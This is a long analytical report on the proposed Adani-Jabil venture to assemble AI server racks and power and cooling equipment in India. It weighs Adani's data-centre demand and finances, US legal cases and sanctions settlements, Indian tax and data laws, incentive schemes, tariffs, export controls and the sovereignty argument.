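At $20 billion per gigawatt, the plan's budget is more than buildings alone would cost, judging by Adani's own projects, but less than the cost of buildings full of current NVIDIA racks. At the Telangana and Odisha rates, 5 GW of buildings would cost $37 billion to $58 billion. The remaining $42 billion to $63 billion could buy racks for between a third and a half of the capacity. It could also go on power lines and energy storage, since Adani Enterprises described the plan as combining renewable generation and transmission with computing. The group has promised a separate $55 billion for renewable energy, but it has not said exactly which spending belongs to each budget.

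If the $100 billion is only for the 3 GW that Adani wants to add to its "existing" 2 GW, it comes to $33 billion per gigawatt, almost enough to cover the racks too. However, in June Adani Enterprises linked the $100 billion to the full 5 GW, and in February it had included servers in the other $150 billion. Most likely, Adani would pay for the data centres and their power supply, and tenants would pay for most of the computers.

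Adani may buy some computers itself. In February it promised to reserve "a significant portion of GPU capacity" for Indian start-ups and researchers. That would be difficult unless it owned GPUs or had a tenant willing to set them aside. Equipping a tenth of the 5 GW with Vera Rubin racks would take about 1,700 racks and cost $13 billion.

In the February filing, four months before the Jabil announcement, Adani Enterprises also said the group would "co-invest in domestic manufacturing partnerships" for products including transformers, power electronics and industrial cooling. Power and cooling equipment is part of the Jabil plan, but Adani's interest in making it does not depend on that deal. If the talks failed, Adani could look for another partner.

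### AdaniConneX as a precedent

AdaniConneX is a useful precedent because it is also a 50:50 venture between Adani Enterprises and a foreign specialist. The other partner is EdgeConneX, a data centre company owned by the Swedish investment firm EQT. The partners announced the venture in February 2021, aiming for 1 GW of capacity within a decade. They opened their first data centre in Chennai in 2022.

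More than five years after its launch, AdaniConneX still had only the Chennai site in operation, though it was building others in Mumbai, Pune and Hyderabad. Its two parent companies still owned half each. Adani can evidently keep an equal partnership going, raise its ambitions and attract large customers, but it has been much slower to open data centres than to announce them. Some delay is normal because data centres need land, permits and grid connections, which the Jabil factories would also need.

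A slow start also posed less risk to AdaniConneX than it would to the Jabil venture, because a data centre company can sign a tenant before it spends most of the money for a building. A rack factory has to install production lines and test bays, and pass customers' inspections, before it can deliver anything.

The group's best-known customer is Google. In October 2025 the two companies announced a $15 billion AI campus in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. Business Standard called it the largest data centre project yet announced in India. AdaniConneX is developing sites there with a capacity of about 1 GW, according to *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

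In February Adani Enterprises also named Microsoft, for sites in Hyderabad and Pune, and Flipkart, an Indian online retailer that wants a second AI data centre. Adani mentioned more campuses in Noida, near Delhi. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, is a newer customer. It plans to be the only tenant of three 80 MW buildings at Taloja, near Mumbai, with an option on up to 240 MW more. EconoTimes reported that CoreWeave expects the first capacity in mid-2028.

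The Visakhapatnam, Telangana, Odisha and Taloja projects total more than 3.7 GW, so Adani has announced locations for about three-quarters of its 5 GW. These projects are at very different stages. Odisha's government has approved the proposal there and earmarked 250 acres, while the Telangana figure is a five-year target. A subsidiary of Adani Infra (India), another group company, proposed the Odisha project, which does not belong to AdaniConneX. Adani Enterprises may therefore have no direct say over purchasing for that site.

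### Whether Adani's data centres would guarantee orders

Adani would choose the racks only where it bought the computers, so its plan for 5 GW of AI data centres does not guarantee enough orders to fill a rack factory. Google designs its own AI chips and servers and already has manufacturers for them. CoreWeave's whole business is renting out GPUs, so it will almost certainly select the machines at Taloja. If the Taloja buildings provided 240 MW for computers, they could hold about 1,060 Vera Rubin racks worth $8 billion, and AdaniConneX could not direct any of that money to the venture.

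Adani could still introduce the venture to its tenants. A company already negotiating with Adani over a building might agree to test a rack from the factory, especially if local production saved it time. The venture would then have to compete with the suppliers that company already uses.

Adani has more influence over the power and cooling equipment, which the owner of a colocation building normally buys. In KPMG's forecast of spending on data centre construction in India, cooling and the power equipment inside data centres make up about 47% of the total. If Adani built another 3 GW at the same cost per gigawatt as its Telangana or Odisha project, it would spend $22 billion to $35 billion, including roughly $10 billion to $16 billion on power and cooling.

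The venture could not win all of that, because generators, batteries and some other items are not on its product list. If it won half, and Adani spread its orders evenly from 2028 to 2035, the venture would have sales of about $650 million to $1 billion a year. Assembling every rack in the same buildings would bring in only about $190 million a year if customers supplied the chips. This equipment could therefore be a more valuable part of the link with Adani than the racks, although much of the revenue would go on copper, steel and other materials.

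The New Indian Express reported, for example, that the Visakhapatnam project's air-cooled systems would reduce the use of fresh water. "Air-cooled" probably describes how heat leaves the buildings, not how it leaves the chips, so the site could still have liquid-cooled racks. It would also need many outdoor dry coolers, which the venture might make.

Even these orders are not guaranteed. The companies did not announce any commitment by Adani's data centres to buy from the venture, either in June or in October. EdgeConneX would want AdaniConneX to pay a fair price. A tenant that takes a whole building also often specifies or approves the main electrical and cooling equipment, because a failure would stop its computers. CoreWeave and Google could each insist on a supplier with a longer record.

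Timing is another limit, because developers usually order large transformers and switchgear a year or more before a building opens. A site due in mid-2028 needs its equipment ordered by about mid-2027, when the Jabil factories might still be under construction. The venture is therefore more likely to supply the later phases of Adani's plan, which have the least certain dates.

### Whether rival data centre owners would buy

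The venture would also want to sell to other Indian data centre owners, many of which compete with Adani for tenants. Reliance Industries, for instance, plans a ₹1.08 trillion AI data centre in Andhra Pradesh, which would cost slightly more than Adani's project in Odisha.

A rival data centre operator would have two good reasons to hesitate before buying from the factory. An order for transformers and cooling units reveals how large a new building will be, when it will open and how much power its racks will draw, and Adani could use that information to approach the same tenant. The rival might also worry that the factory would supply Adani's buildings first in a shortage, leaving the rival's tenant waiting.

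However, companies often buy from competitors when the product is good enough. Samsung has long sold screens and memory chips to Apple, its main rival in smartphones. Jabil's half-ownership would also help, because a contract manufacturer that leaked one customer's plans to another would soon lose both customers. The partners could put Jabil in charge of sales, keep order details from Adani's data centre staff and promise delivery dates with penalties for delay. A rival facing a two-year wait for a transformer elsewhere might accept those terms.

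Adani's rivalry with other data centre owners should matter less for racks. Microsoft, for example, could buy the same rack for a building owned by Adani or by one of its competitors, and the owner would have little reason to object. For power and cooling equipment, Adani's own orders are easiest to win, but rival owners have the most reason to buy elsewhere. If the venture relied too heavily on Adani, a delay to the group's building programme would leave the factories short of work.

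### What power, ports and land would add to a factory

Gautam Adani said in October that the venture would combine Jabil's manufacturing with his group's "integrated strengths in energy, infrastructure and data centres", IANS reported. Energy is a major advantage for a data centre but only a minor one for a factory.

Discounted electricity saves a data centre operator far more than it saves a company assembling racks. A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative price of ₹8 each, that costs about $780 million, so a 10% discount saves $78 million a year. Testing one Vera Rubin rack at full power for two days uses about 10,900 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $970 at the same price. A 10% discount saves $97 on a product that sells for $7.8 million. Even free electricity would save the assembler less than 1% of what it earns from the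 rack.

For the factory, getting a reliable grid connection quickly would matter more than a low electricity price, and far more if it brought the opening forward by six months. If the factory made 2 GW of Vera Rubin racks in a year of 300 working days and tested each for two days, the racks being tested would draw about 13 MW, excluding cooling. Adani companies build substations and transmission lines, so they may be able to secure a connection sooner than Jabil could.

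Adani's renewable energy might also appeal to customers with climate targets. Adani Green Energy is building a 30 GW project at Khavda in Gujarat, and more than 10 GW of it was running in February. But a factory that works at night would need stored energy, wind or grid power as well as solar. Renewable power at the factory also wouldn't reduce most of the emissions from making a rack, which come from chips and other parts that suppliers make elsewhere.

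The ports would help more with transformers than with racks. If a finished Vera Rubin rack spent 30 days at sea and the money tied up in it cost 8% a year, the delay alone would cost about $51,000, or a third of what the assembler earns from the rack. Flying the 1.8-tonne rack at $6 a kilogram would cost about $11,000, plus the cost of flying its packaging. A manufacturer would therefore usually prefer to export racks by air, which makes the group's airports more useful for them than its ports. Transformers are much heavier for their value, and the largest can weigh over 100 tonnes. They normally travel by sea, as would much of the factories' imported steel.

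Adani's copper business could help too, since transformers, bus bars and cooling coils need a lot of copper. Copper sells at world prices, so the venture is unlikely to get a large discount, but it might get more reliable supplies and shorter delivery times.

Adani's land is useful mainly because Adani can prepare it quickly. The factories would need far less than the 250 acres earmarked in Odisha, and Adani could build the shell while Jabil ordered machines and trained staff. Other Indian developers could do this too, so the land is more a convenience for Jabil than a unique advantage. Unlike an ordinary landlord, though, Adani would also pay for half of the business.

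### Whether Adani can pay for both plans

The factories would be a small commitment for Adani Enterprises. In the earlier examples, the factories cost $600 million to $2 billion and half of the money is borrowed, so each partner pays $75 million to $250 million a year for two years. That is about 2% to 6% of the roughly $4 billion Adani Enterprises plans to invest annually. Chip inventory could cost much more, but only if the venture had to buy the chips.

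The data centre plan is far more demanding, at $100 billion over ten years, or an average of $10 billion a year. The group reported earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation of about $10 billion in the year to March 2025. But it also has to pay interest and tax and invest in its other businesses, so it could not fund the data centres from earnings alone. It reported net debt of about 2.6 times those earnings, or roughly $26 billion, which was manageable for a company with steady income from ports and power lines.

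Adani would have to rely on lenders and partners, as most data centre developers do. If AdaniConneX carried out the whole plan, borrowed 70% of the money and took the rest equally from its two owners, lenders would have to provide $70 billion and Adani Enterprises would pay $15 billion over ten years. Even then, Adani Enterprises would be paying $1.5 billion a year, more than a third of its planned annual investment.

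The loans so far are much smaller. EconoTimes reported, citing Bloomberg, that AdaniConneX was in talks in November with banks including DBS, MUFG and ING for about $1.5 billion of offshore financing. The banks had not agreed on final terms. AdaniConneX subsidiaries have also arranged an $800 million short-term loan for five projects in Telangana. Together, the two loans would cover about 2.3% of the $100 billion.

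Banks are willing to consider lending to AdaniConneX, but the later stages of the plan will depend on signed tenants, because a long lease from a company like Microsoft gives a bank good reason to finance a building.

### The US cases and the Iran settlement

Gautam Adani no longer faces US criminal charges from the indictment unsealed in November 2024. Prosecutors alleged a scheme to pay Indian officials about $265 million in bribes for solar power contracts. They charged Adani, his nephew Sagar Adani and another executive, Vneet Jaain, with conspiracy and fraud for allegedly hiding the scheme from American investors and lenders. The Adani group has consistently denied wrongdoing.

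The Justice Department asked the court to drop the case in May 2026. On 10 August, Judge Nicholas Garaufis (2026), in *Memorandum & Order*, dismissed the charges against the three men "with prejudice", so prosecutors cannot bring them again. He accepted only one of the department's reasons, which was that a court might find the company's statements about its anti-bribery policies too vague for investors to have relied on. That would weaken the fraud charges.

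The dismissal does not clear the men of the allegations. Garaufis expressed no opinion on the merits and called the irregularities in the department's decision "concerning". The official who made the decision had worked largely with defence lawyers, apparently without input from the investigators. Adani's lawyers had suggested that his earlier pledge to invest $10 billion in the United States could form part of a resolution, but Garaufis was satisfied, on the evidence before him, that the pledge did not influence the decision. Adani welcomed the ruling "with humility and deep respect for the judicial process", according to ARY News' *Adani criminal case in US* (2026), a Reuters report.

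Garaufis did not dismiss the charges against five other defendants, who had worked for the solar company Azure Power or a Canadian pension fund that invested in it. The Wire reported that he refused again on 3 September but left the department free to make another request.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had brought a civil case over the same alleged scheme. In May it announced a proposed settlement (*Gautam Adani and Sagar Adani*, 2026). Gautam Adani agreed to pay $6 million and Sagar Adani $12 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. The court has since entered a final judgment against Gautam Adani, according to The Pioneer's *US court permanently dismisses fraud case against Gautam Adani, nephew Sagar* (2026).

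The end of these cases should make it easier for the group to raise money. Garaufis cited a Bloomberg Law report from July that the group had announced nearly $15 billion of investment commitments in one week. Jabil announced its plan with Adani four weeks after the Justice Department moved to drop the charges, and signed the memorandum two months after the court agreed. Jabil may not have waited for either event, but a listed American company would have found it harder to justify a partnership while its partner's chairman was under indictment.

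In a separate settlement in May, Adani Enterprises itself agreed to pay $275 million over 32 apparent violations of US sanctions on Iran, according to the *Settlement Agreement* (2026) published by OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. Between November 2023 and June 2025, the company bought liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader that claimed to supply gas from Oman and Iraq. OFAC concluded that warning signs should have alerted the company that the gas came from Iran. It judged the apparent violations "egregious" but credited the company with cooperating and taking corrective measures.

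This settlement matters more for the venture than the solar case, because a company that exports AI hardware has to check where its goods come from and where they go. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries, and a buyer can use a trading company to hide the final destination. Jabil has long experience with such rules. It would have good reason to insist on running the venture's export checks itself, and chip suppliers might well ask Jabil to do so.

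## Whether India is a good base for making and exporting AI hardware

India is a reasonable place to assemble AI racks, but the two laws that Adani and Jabil cite do little to support their case. The tax holiday for data centres benefits foreign cloud companies, and the data protection law regulates where companies keep data, not where they buy computers. Some less publicised tax exemptions for electronics manufacturing would help the venture more than either law.

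In its June release, Adani Enterprises made three claims about India:

1. The tax holiday "significantly enhances the global export competitiveness of India-based manufacturing".
2. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act and India's wider concern with data sovereignty are increasing demand for hardware made in India.
3. India can turn from an importer of digital infrastructure into a major exporter of AI hardware.

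### Who gets the tax holiday

The tax holiday became law on 30 March 2026, when the president approved that year's Finance Act, according to EY's *Finance Bill 2026 receives President's assent* (2026). Until 31 March 2047, it exempts foreign companies from Indian tax on certain income they earn by using Indian data centres.

Without the exemption, a cloud company that served German customers from computers in Mumbai might owe Indian tax on part of that income. Finance ministry sources told DT Next that the exemption was meant to remove this risk.

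The text of the clause, reproduced by TaxGuru, sets several conditions. The foreign company has to:

- buy its data centre services from a centre that an Indian company operates
- not own or operate any of that centre's infrastructure or resources
- sell to users in India only through an Indian reseller
- give the tax authorities the information they ask for.

At first the government also had to approve the foreign company and the data centre by name. Parliament dropped that requirement in August and allowed the Indian operator to lease its data centre instead of owning it. The president approved those changes on 17 August, according to Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026).

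The Indian data centre operator and the reseller still owe tax on their profits, according to a government explainer, PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). If the operator belongs to the same group as the cloud company, the tax office will accept a profit of 15% of the operator's costs. Such an operator spending $100 million a year would declare a profit of $15 million and pay about $3.8 million in tax at India's usual rate of roughly 25%. If its foreign parent earned $50 million from customers abroad using the same computers, the parent would owe India no tax on that income.

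None of this lowers the cost of making a rack. The exemption doesn't cover a manufacturer's profits, wages, parts or import duties, so a factory exporting a rack to Germany would pay the same tax with or without it. A cloud company can also claim the exemption even if all the racks in the data centre it uses were made in Taiwan. The first claim therefore doesn't follow from the law the companies cite.

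The holiday could still help exports indirectly, by increasing demand in India and letting a factory spread its fixed costs over more racks. If those costs were $100 million a year, they would come to about $77,000 a rack for a factory making 1,300 Vera Rubin racks a year, and $23,000 for one making 4,400. The difference is more than a third of what an assembler earns from a rack, but only 0.7% of the price the customer pays. The venture would get that saving only if it won the extra orders against imports.

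It is also hard to tell how much demand the tax holiday has created. PIB counted nearly $70 billion of data centre investment under way and another $90 billion announced. But it published those figures only two weeks after the Budget, so most of the investment decisions must have come earlier. Google, for example, announced its Visakhapatnam campus with Adani in October 2025. The holiday is more likely to influence later phases of such projects.

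### How the holiday could change who buys the racks

The ownership condition could affect the venture in a way the companies have not mentioned. The law counts servers, storage and networking equipment among the resources a data centre uses to provide its services, so a foreign cloud company that brought its own computers into a colocation building would probably break the condition that it own none of the centre's resources. An Indian company would have to own them instead.

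That company could be AdaniConneX, which would then help choose the racks. But a hyperscaler would more likely use its own Indian subsidiary, which would order the racks its parent had already tested. The tax office's 15% rule for related companies makes this arrangement easy.

The foreign company also has to be careful about how much control it keeps over servers in India. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026), in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, warn that a company with significant control could still have a taxable presence there and might lose the exemption. This gives Indian operators a little more influence over purchasing than in an ordinary colocation deal.

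The government could create demand for Indian racks by making local purchases a condition of the tax holiday, but it is unlikely to do so. The August law leaves room for this, because it lets the government set further conditions for data centres. However, Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, has argued against using the holiday to impose "sourcing conditions", according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also prohibit subsidies that depend on buying domestic goods, and in 2016 India lost a WTO case over a similar requirement for solar equipment.

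### The tax exemptions that would help a factory

Two other exemptions apply to electronics manufacturing itself. Both require the factory to be in a customs bonded area, where a company can store and process imported goods without paying import duty unless it sells them in India.

| Exemption | Who benefits | Exempt income | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre holiday | Foreign cloud company | Income from using an Indian data centre | March 2047 |
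| Equipment | Foreign company that has electronics made in India | Income from supplying machines and tools to its manufacturer | Tax year 2040–41 |
| Components | Foreign supplier with stock in a bonded warehouse | Income from selling those parts to a manufacturer | March 2041 |

The equipment exemption originally covered "electronic goods" and was due to end in 2030–31. In August, Parliament extended it by ten years and replaced the general term with a list. Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) includes phones, laptops, tablets, servers and their sub-assemblies in the list. The venture's compute trays should qualify as servers. A power shelf or cold plate might count as a sub-assembly, but transformers, switchgear and a building's cooling plant are not on the list.

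The equipment exemption applies only if the factory makes the goods for the same foreign company that owns the equipment. A hyperscaler could qualify by lending the venture equipment to test the racks it had ordered. If Jabil lent the equipment and the venture sold the racks directly to the hyperscaler, Jabil probably would not qualify, because the venture would not be building for Jabil. Jabil might qualify if it took the order and hired the venture to fill it, but that would give Jabil more control over customers, which Adani might not want.

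The component exemption is more flexible. According to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, the manufacturer can be working for any foreign company, not just the one that supplies the parts. NVIDIA could therefore keep GPUs in a warehouse beside the factory, sell them to the venture as needed, and pay no Indian tax on the sale, provided the venture was building for a foreign customer. The exemption began on 1 October 2026 (Joseph, *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, 2026).

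In her February Budget speech, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had offered such suppliers a tax of about 0.7%, based on an assumed profit of 2%. She called this "much lower than in competing jurisdictions", according to New Kerala's *Tax Holiday Till 2047* (2026). The August law removes the tax, which would have been about $48,000, or a third of what the assembler earns, on the $6.9 million of chips and memory in a Vera Rubin rack.

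But a supplier could usually have avoided the tax by selling from a warehouse in Singapore. The larger benefit is that parts would be close to the factory while the supplier still owned them. If suppliers kept most of the stock in their own warehouses, a venture making 1 GW of Vera Rubin racks a year could hold ten days of parts, worth about $0.9 billion, instead of 60 days, worth about $5.6 billion. NVIDIA has little reason to agree to this while it can sell every chip it makes, but makers of more plentiful parts might.

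These exemptions bring India closer to its competitors but don't put it far ahead. Mexico's maquiladora system, for instance, has for decades given foreign companies favourable tax treatment on machines and parts in contract factories. The venture itself would also pay India's usual tax rate on its profits, because a special 15% rate for new manufacturers applied only to those that started production by March 2024.

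### What the data protection law requires

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs how organisations collect, use and protect information about people. It does not regulate where their computers come from.

India's data protection law does not require companies to keep all personal data in India. The main provision, *Section 16 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Indian Kanoon, 2023), lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names. Companies can send data to any other country unless a stricter rule applies, such as the 2018 order by India's central bank that payment companies store their payment data only in India.

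The rules under the Act are stricter for organisations that the government designates because of the amount or sensitivity of the data they hold. These organisations must keep certain personal data, and records of how it moves, in India, according to DSCI's *FAQs on Data Fiduciary and Significant Data Fiduciary*. The government will decide, on a committee's advice, which data this covers.

If a designated bank has to keep its customer records in India, that rule creates demand for data centres there, and so for racks, but gives the bank no reason to prefer racks made in India. The bank could store the records in Mumbai on a server assembled in Taiwan, but not in Singapore, even on a server assembled in Chennai.

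The transfer rules were not in force when the companies made their claim in June. They take effect on 13 May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*. Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* reports that the electronics ministry has proposed enforcing them sooner, but in September 2026 Dhumal's *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet* still treated them as future law. Companies were already changing their contracts to prepare, so the rules may also have influenced some data centre decisions.

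The law also has little effect on the foreign business that the tax holiday is meant to attract. The official text, published by TRAI (2024), exempts most processing of foreigners' data in India under a contract with a foreign company. A cloud provider serving Germans from Mumbai would be there by choice and could move the work elsewhere if India became expensive.

Other Indian rules do concern where machines are made. Since November 2023, companies have needed authorisation to import laptops and servers, although the government has generally granted it. A 2017 procurement order gives Indian products preference in government purchases. A product must get at least half its value from India to qualify for the highest preference, and one with less than 20% is excluded from most tenders.

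Those limits would be hard for AI racks to meet, because imported chips and memory would keep the Indian content of a Vera Rubin rack to at most 12%. Ministries can choose how to calculate local content, and an easier formula for AI servers would help the venture far more than the data protection law does.

### India's trade in computers and its incentive schemes

India still imports far more electronics than it exports. In the financial year 2024–25, it imported about $100 billion and exported $38.6 billion, according to the commerce ministry. The gap is proportionally wider for computers. In 2023–24, India imported about $8.4 billion of laptops, tablets, desktops and servers and exported only hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. These figures predate most of India's large AI projects, so server imports have probably grown a great deal since.

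The government has tried to change this with production-linked incentives, which pay manufacturers a percentage of their additional sales. The first scheme for computers, in 2021, attracted little interest. A larger one replaced it in 2023 and offered makers of laptops, tablets, desktops and servers ₹170 billion ($1.9 billion) over six years. The government approved 27 companies, including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Foxconn, and expected them to produce ₹3.5 trillion of equipment.

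After about 18 months, the companies had made roughly ₹100 billion of equipment, or 3% of the target, and created about 3,900 of an expected 50,000 jobs. At that pace, the scheme would have reached only about an eighth of its target in six years. Output has probably risen since, because new factories take time to build.

The scheme pays about 5% of additional sales on average. On a Vera Rubin rack, that would be $390,000, more than two and a half times what the assembler earns from its work. The government has reason to be cautious, because it could pay more for the assembly than the assembly is worth. Applications closed in 2023, so the venture would need a new round or a successor scheme, and the government would probably limit payments on imported chips.

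A separate scheme supports components such as circuit boards, connectors and enclosures. PIB reported 149 applications, and by January 2026 the government had approved 46 projects with planned investment of about ₹546 billion. In February it raised the scheme's budget from about ₹220 billion to ₹400 billion. The scheme could eventually give the venture local suppliers, but they would likely make some of the cheaper parts of a rack. A new factory is also unlikely to start with the most complex circuit boards, because they have so many layers.

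### The smartphone precedent

Smartphones are the best evidence that India can become a major exporter of complicated electronics. According to the government, India produced about ₹180 billion of mobile phones in 2014–15 and ₹5.45 trillion in 2024–25. Exports grew from ₹15 billion to about ₹2 trillion over the same period. In the second quarter of 2025, India assembled 44% of the smartphones that the United States imported, up from 13% a year earlier, according to the research firm Canalys.

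Apple's suppliers began assembling iPhones in India in 2017, and the government introduced its phone incentives in 2020. In the year to March 2025, Indian factories produced about $22 billion of iPhones, roughly a fifth of the world's total. Reaching that scale took about eight years, with Apple, a very large customer, moving its orders and persuading its suppliers to follow.

Value added in India has grown more slowly than phone assembly. The government puts it at 18% to 20% of a phone's price. A study by the Centre for Development Studies, an Indian research institute, estimated 23% for 2022–23, including the work of Indian suppliers. The rest pays for imported chips, screens, cameras and other parts.

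The economists Raghuram Rajan, Rahul Chauhan and Rohit Lamba argued in 2023 that the phone boom might not have improved India's trade balance, because it had increased imports of parts. Ministers replied that the economists' calculation included parts that went into other products. Both sides accept that India learned to assemble phones well, but they disagree mainly about how many of the imported chips and circuit boards went into phones, which customs figures do not show.

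AI racks would produce even less local value per dollar exported. If India exported 1 GW of Vera Rubin racks a year, its electronics exports would rise by about $34 billion, almost doubling from their 2024–25 level. If the venture assembled the racks and made every power supply and cooling part inside them, its share of that $34 billion would be about $1.2 billion. India exported about $24 billion of smartphones in 2024–25, which, at a 20% local share, contained $4.8 billion of Indian value.

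India also had two advantages in phones that it would not have in racks. It protected its phone factories with an import duty that reached 20%, while servers enter India duty-free under a WTO agreement on information technology. Phone assembly also takes many workers, so India's lower wages make a noticeable difference. Wages matter much less for a rack, because the assembler's entire income from it is about 2% of the price.

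Rack makers might catch up faster than phone makers did, because India already has engineers who know how to run electronics factories, and Jabil's Indian plants make networking equipment. But if the venture's first factory opened in 2028 and exports took eight years to grow, as they did for iPhones, it would reach full scale in about 2036, three years after the companies' $3 trillion forecast ends.

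### American tariffs

The United States is the largest market for AI racks and normally charges no duty on servers from India, Taiwan, Mexico or most other countries. But the additional tariffs that President Trump has imposed since 2025 have changed repeatedly, so future duties are uncertain.

In April 2025 Trump exempted servers and other computers from his "reciprocal" tariffs, which applied to goods from nearly every country. Indian servers stayed exempt when he raised the general rate on Indian goods to 50% in August. In early 2026 he agreed to general rates of 18% for India and 15% for Taiwan. The Supreme Court then ruled in February that the law he had used did not allow him to impose tariffs. He replaced those tariffs with a surcharge under another law, which limits it to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

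A separate 25% tariff applies to certain advanced AI chips and products containing them. Trump imposed it in January 2026 on national security grounds but exempted chips for data centres in the United States. While that exemption lasts, the tariff should not affect racks shipped from India to American hyperscalers. The same order left open the possibility of broader chip tariffs later.

Even a small difference between countries' tariffs could decide where a customer buys its racks. Each percentage point of tariff adds $78,000 to the cost of a $7.8 million rack, more than half of what the assembler earns on it. If the rates of 18% for India and 15% for Taiwan had applied to servers, an Indian rack would have cost $234,000 more to import than a Taiwanese one, which is more than the venture would have earned from assembling it.

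Mexico is a particularly strong competitor. Its factories already assemble many of the AI servers used in the United States and can deliver them by truck. Goods that meet the rules of the North American trade agreement have also been exempt from most of the new tariffs. India would be better placed to export to Europe, the Middle East and the rest of Asia, which are no closer to Mexico than to India.

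In 2025, the United States extended its steel and aluminium tariffs to many products that contain those metals, including transformers. An Indian transformer could therefore face a higher American tariff than an Indian rack, which weakens the case for exporting the venture's power equipment to the United States.

### Export controls on AI chips

A factory in India also depends on American export policy, because US controls apply to NVIDIA's chips wherever they go. The rules introduced in October 2023 require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries, but not to India. A supplier can therefore generally ship the chips to an Indian factory without a licence, unless the buyer's parent company is based in a restricted country.

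In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited the number of advanced chips most countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In February 2026 the US and Indian governments promised to increase trade in GPUs and other data centre equipment as part of their trade talks. The current relationship is therefore favourable, but the rules have changed enough that a company planning to run a factory for ten years could not take access to chips for granted.

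American export rules still apply to a chip after it is installed in an Indian rack. The venture would need an American licence to sell the rack to a customer in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, because both are on the restricted list. Sales to most of Europe, Japan or Australia would not normally need one. The Gulf states are building large AI data centres and are close to India, so licensing would affect one of the venture's most natural export markets.

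Chips passing through India have already raised some concern. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had shipped more than a thousand servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips to Russia. The venture would therefore need to check that its racks stayed at their intended locations after delivery.

### Other companies making AI servers in India

The venture would not be the first to make AI servers in India, though the companies already doing so have announced much smaller volumes.

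| Company | Location | Announced output or orders |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo (China) | Puducherry | 50,000 servers for AI work a year, plus 2,400 with GPUs |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with VVDN (US and India) | Manesar | $1 billion of servers over five years |
| Netweb Technologies (India) | Faridabad | ₹17.3 billion order for NVIDIA-based servers in 2025 |

Lenovo announced its plan in September 2024 and intended to export some of the servers. If each of its 2,400 GPU servers held eight GPUs, a common number, they would contain as many GPUs as about 270 Vera Rubin racks. The Adani–Jabil plan, on the smallest interpretation, is for about 1,400 racks a year. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's figure averages $200 million a year, the price of about 26 Vera Rubin racks, and covers mostly ordinary servers.

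Netweb is the closest Indian competitor. It both designs and assembles servers, and has worked with NVIDIA on several generations of chips. Its 2025 order, worth about $190 million, was for the Indian government's AI programme, so it has a record with public buyers, who are the most likely to pay extra for Indian equipment.

These projects are good evidence that suppliers will send AI chips to Indian factories and that customers will accept the servers, but weaker evidence that the same would hold for full liquid-cooled racks in large numbers. The larger threat would come from Foxconn and the other big Taiwanese manufacturers. Foxconn already has huge phone factories in India and could move into AI racks there without having to find a partner or win over the hyperscalers.

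### Whether an Indian-assembled rack is "sovereign"

In June, Adani Enterprises promised a "sovereign-aligned technology ecosystem". Constantin likewise wrote that the "demand case is a sovereignty case". Sovereignty here means that India could keep important computers running without depending on decisions made abroad, but the venture would import its processors.

The best argument for local assembly is that countries can only reduce their dependence on imports gradually, because none makes every part of an AI rack. Even the United States relies on Taiwan to make most of NVIDIA's processors. Indian factories would have trained technicians, spare power supplies and test equipment, so they could repair racks during a crisis. Government inspectors could check boards and firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) before racks were installed in sensitive buildings. Assembly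 could also attract component makers, as it has in phones, and give Indian engineers experience they would need to design their own systems.

India has taken a small step in that direction with Rudra, a server designed by C-DAC, a government research centre. Indian companies can build it and modify the design without a foreign server maker's permission. But Rudra uses Intel processors. Tata, another Indian conglomerate, is building a chip factory in Gujarat, but it will make older types of chip that are far less advanced than NVIDIA's GPUs.

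The argument against local assembly is that assembly is the easiest part of rack production to replace, while processors are the hardest. If the United States stopped selling GPUs to India, the Indian factory would run out of them and close, and foreign factories would be barred from sending finished racks, so India would be short of new racks with or without its own factory. A war that stopped production in Taiwan would have much the same effect. Local assembly would help most in the narrower case where chips were available but foreign factories were serving other customers first.

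India could prepare for a loss of supply more directly by stockpiling GPUs. This would also be expensive, since a reserve of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks would cost about $7.8 billion and be out of date within a few years. But it would provide computing power during an embargo, which an assembly line without chips could not.

Foreign control can also come through software. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara's computers were in India and working throughout. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An AI rack assembled in India would similarly depend on NVIDIA for software updates, and half of the factory would belong to an American company bound by American law.

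The case for sovereignty is therefore fairly weak for AI racks and stronger for the power and cooling equipment around them. An Indian factory could make most of a transformer or cooling unit itself, and could keep supplying data centres if foreign manufacturers had long waiting lists. But India would still depend partly on imports, since it buys much of the special steel for transformer cores from abroad.
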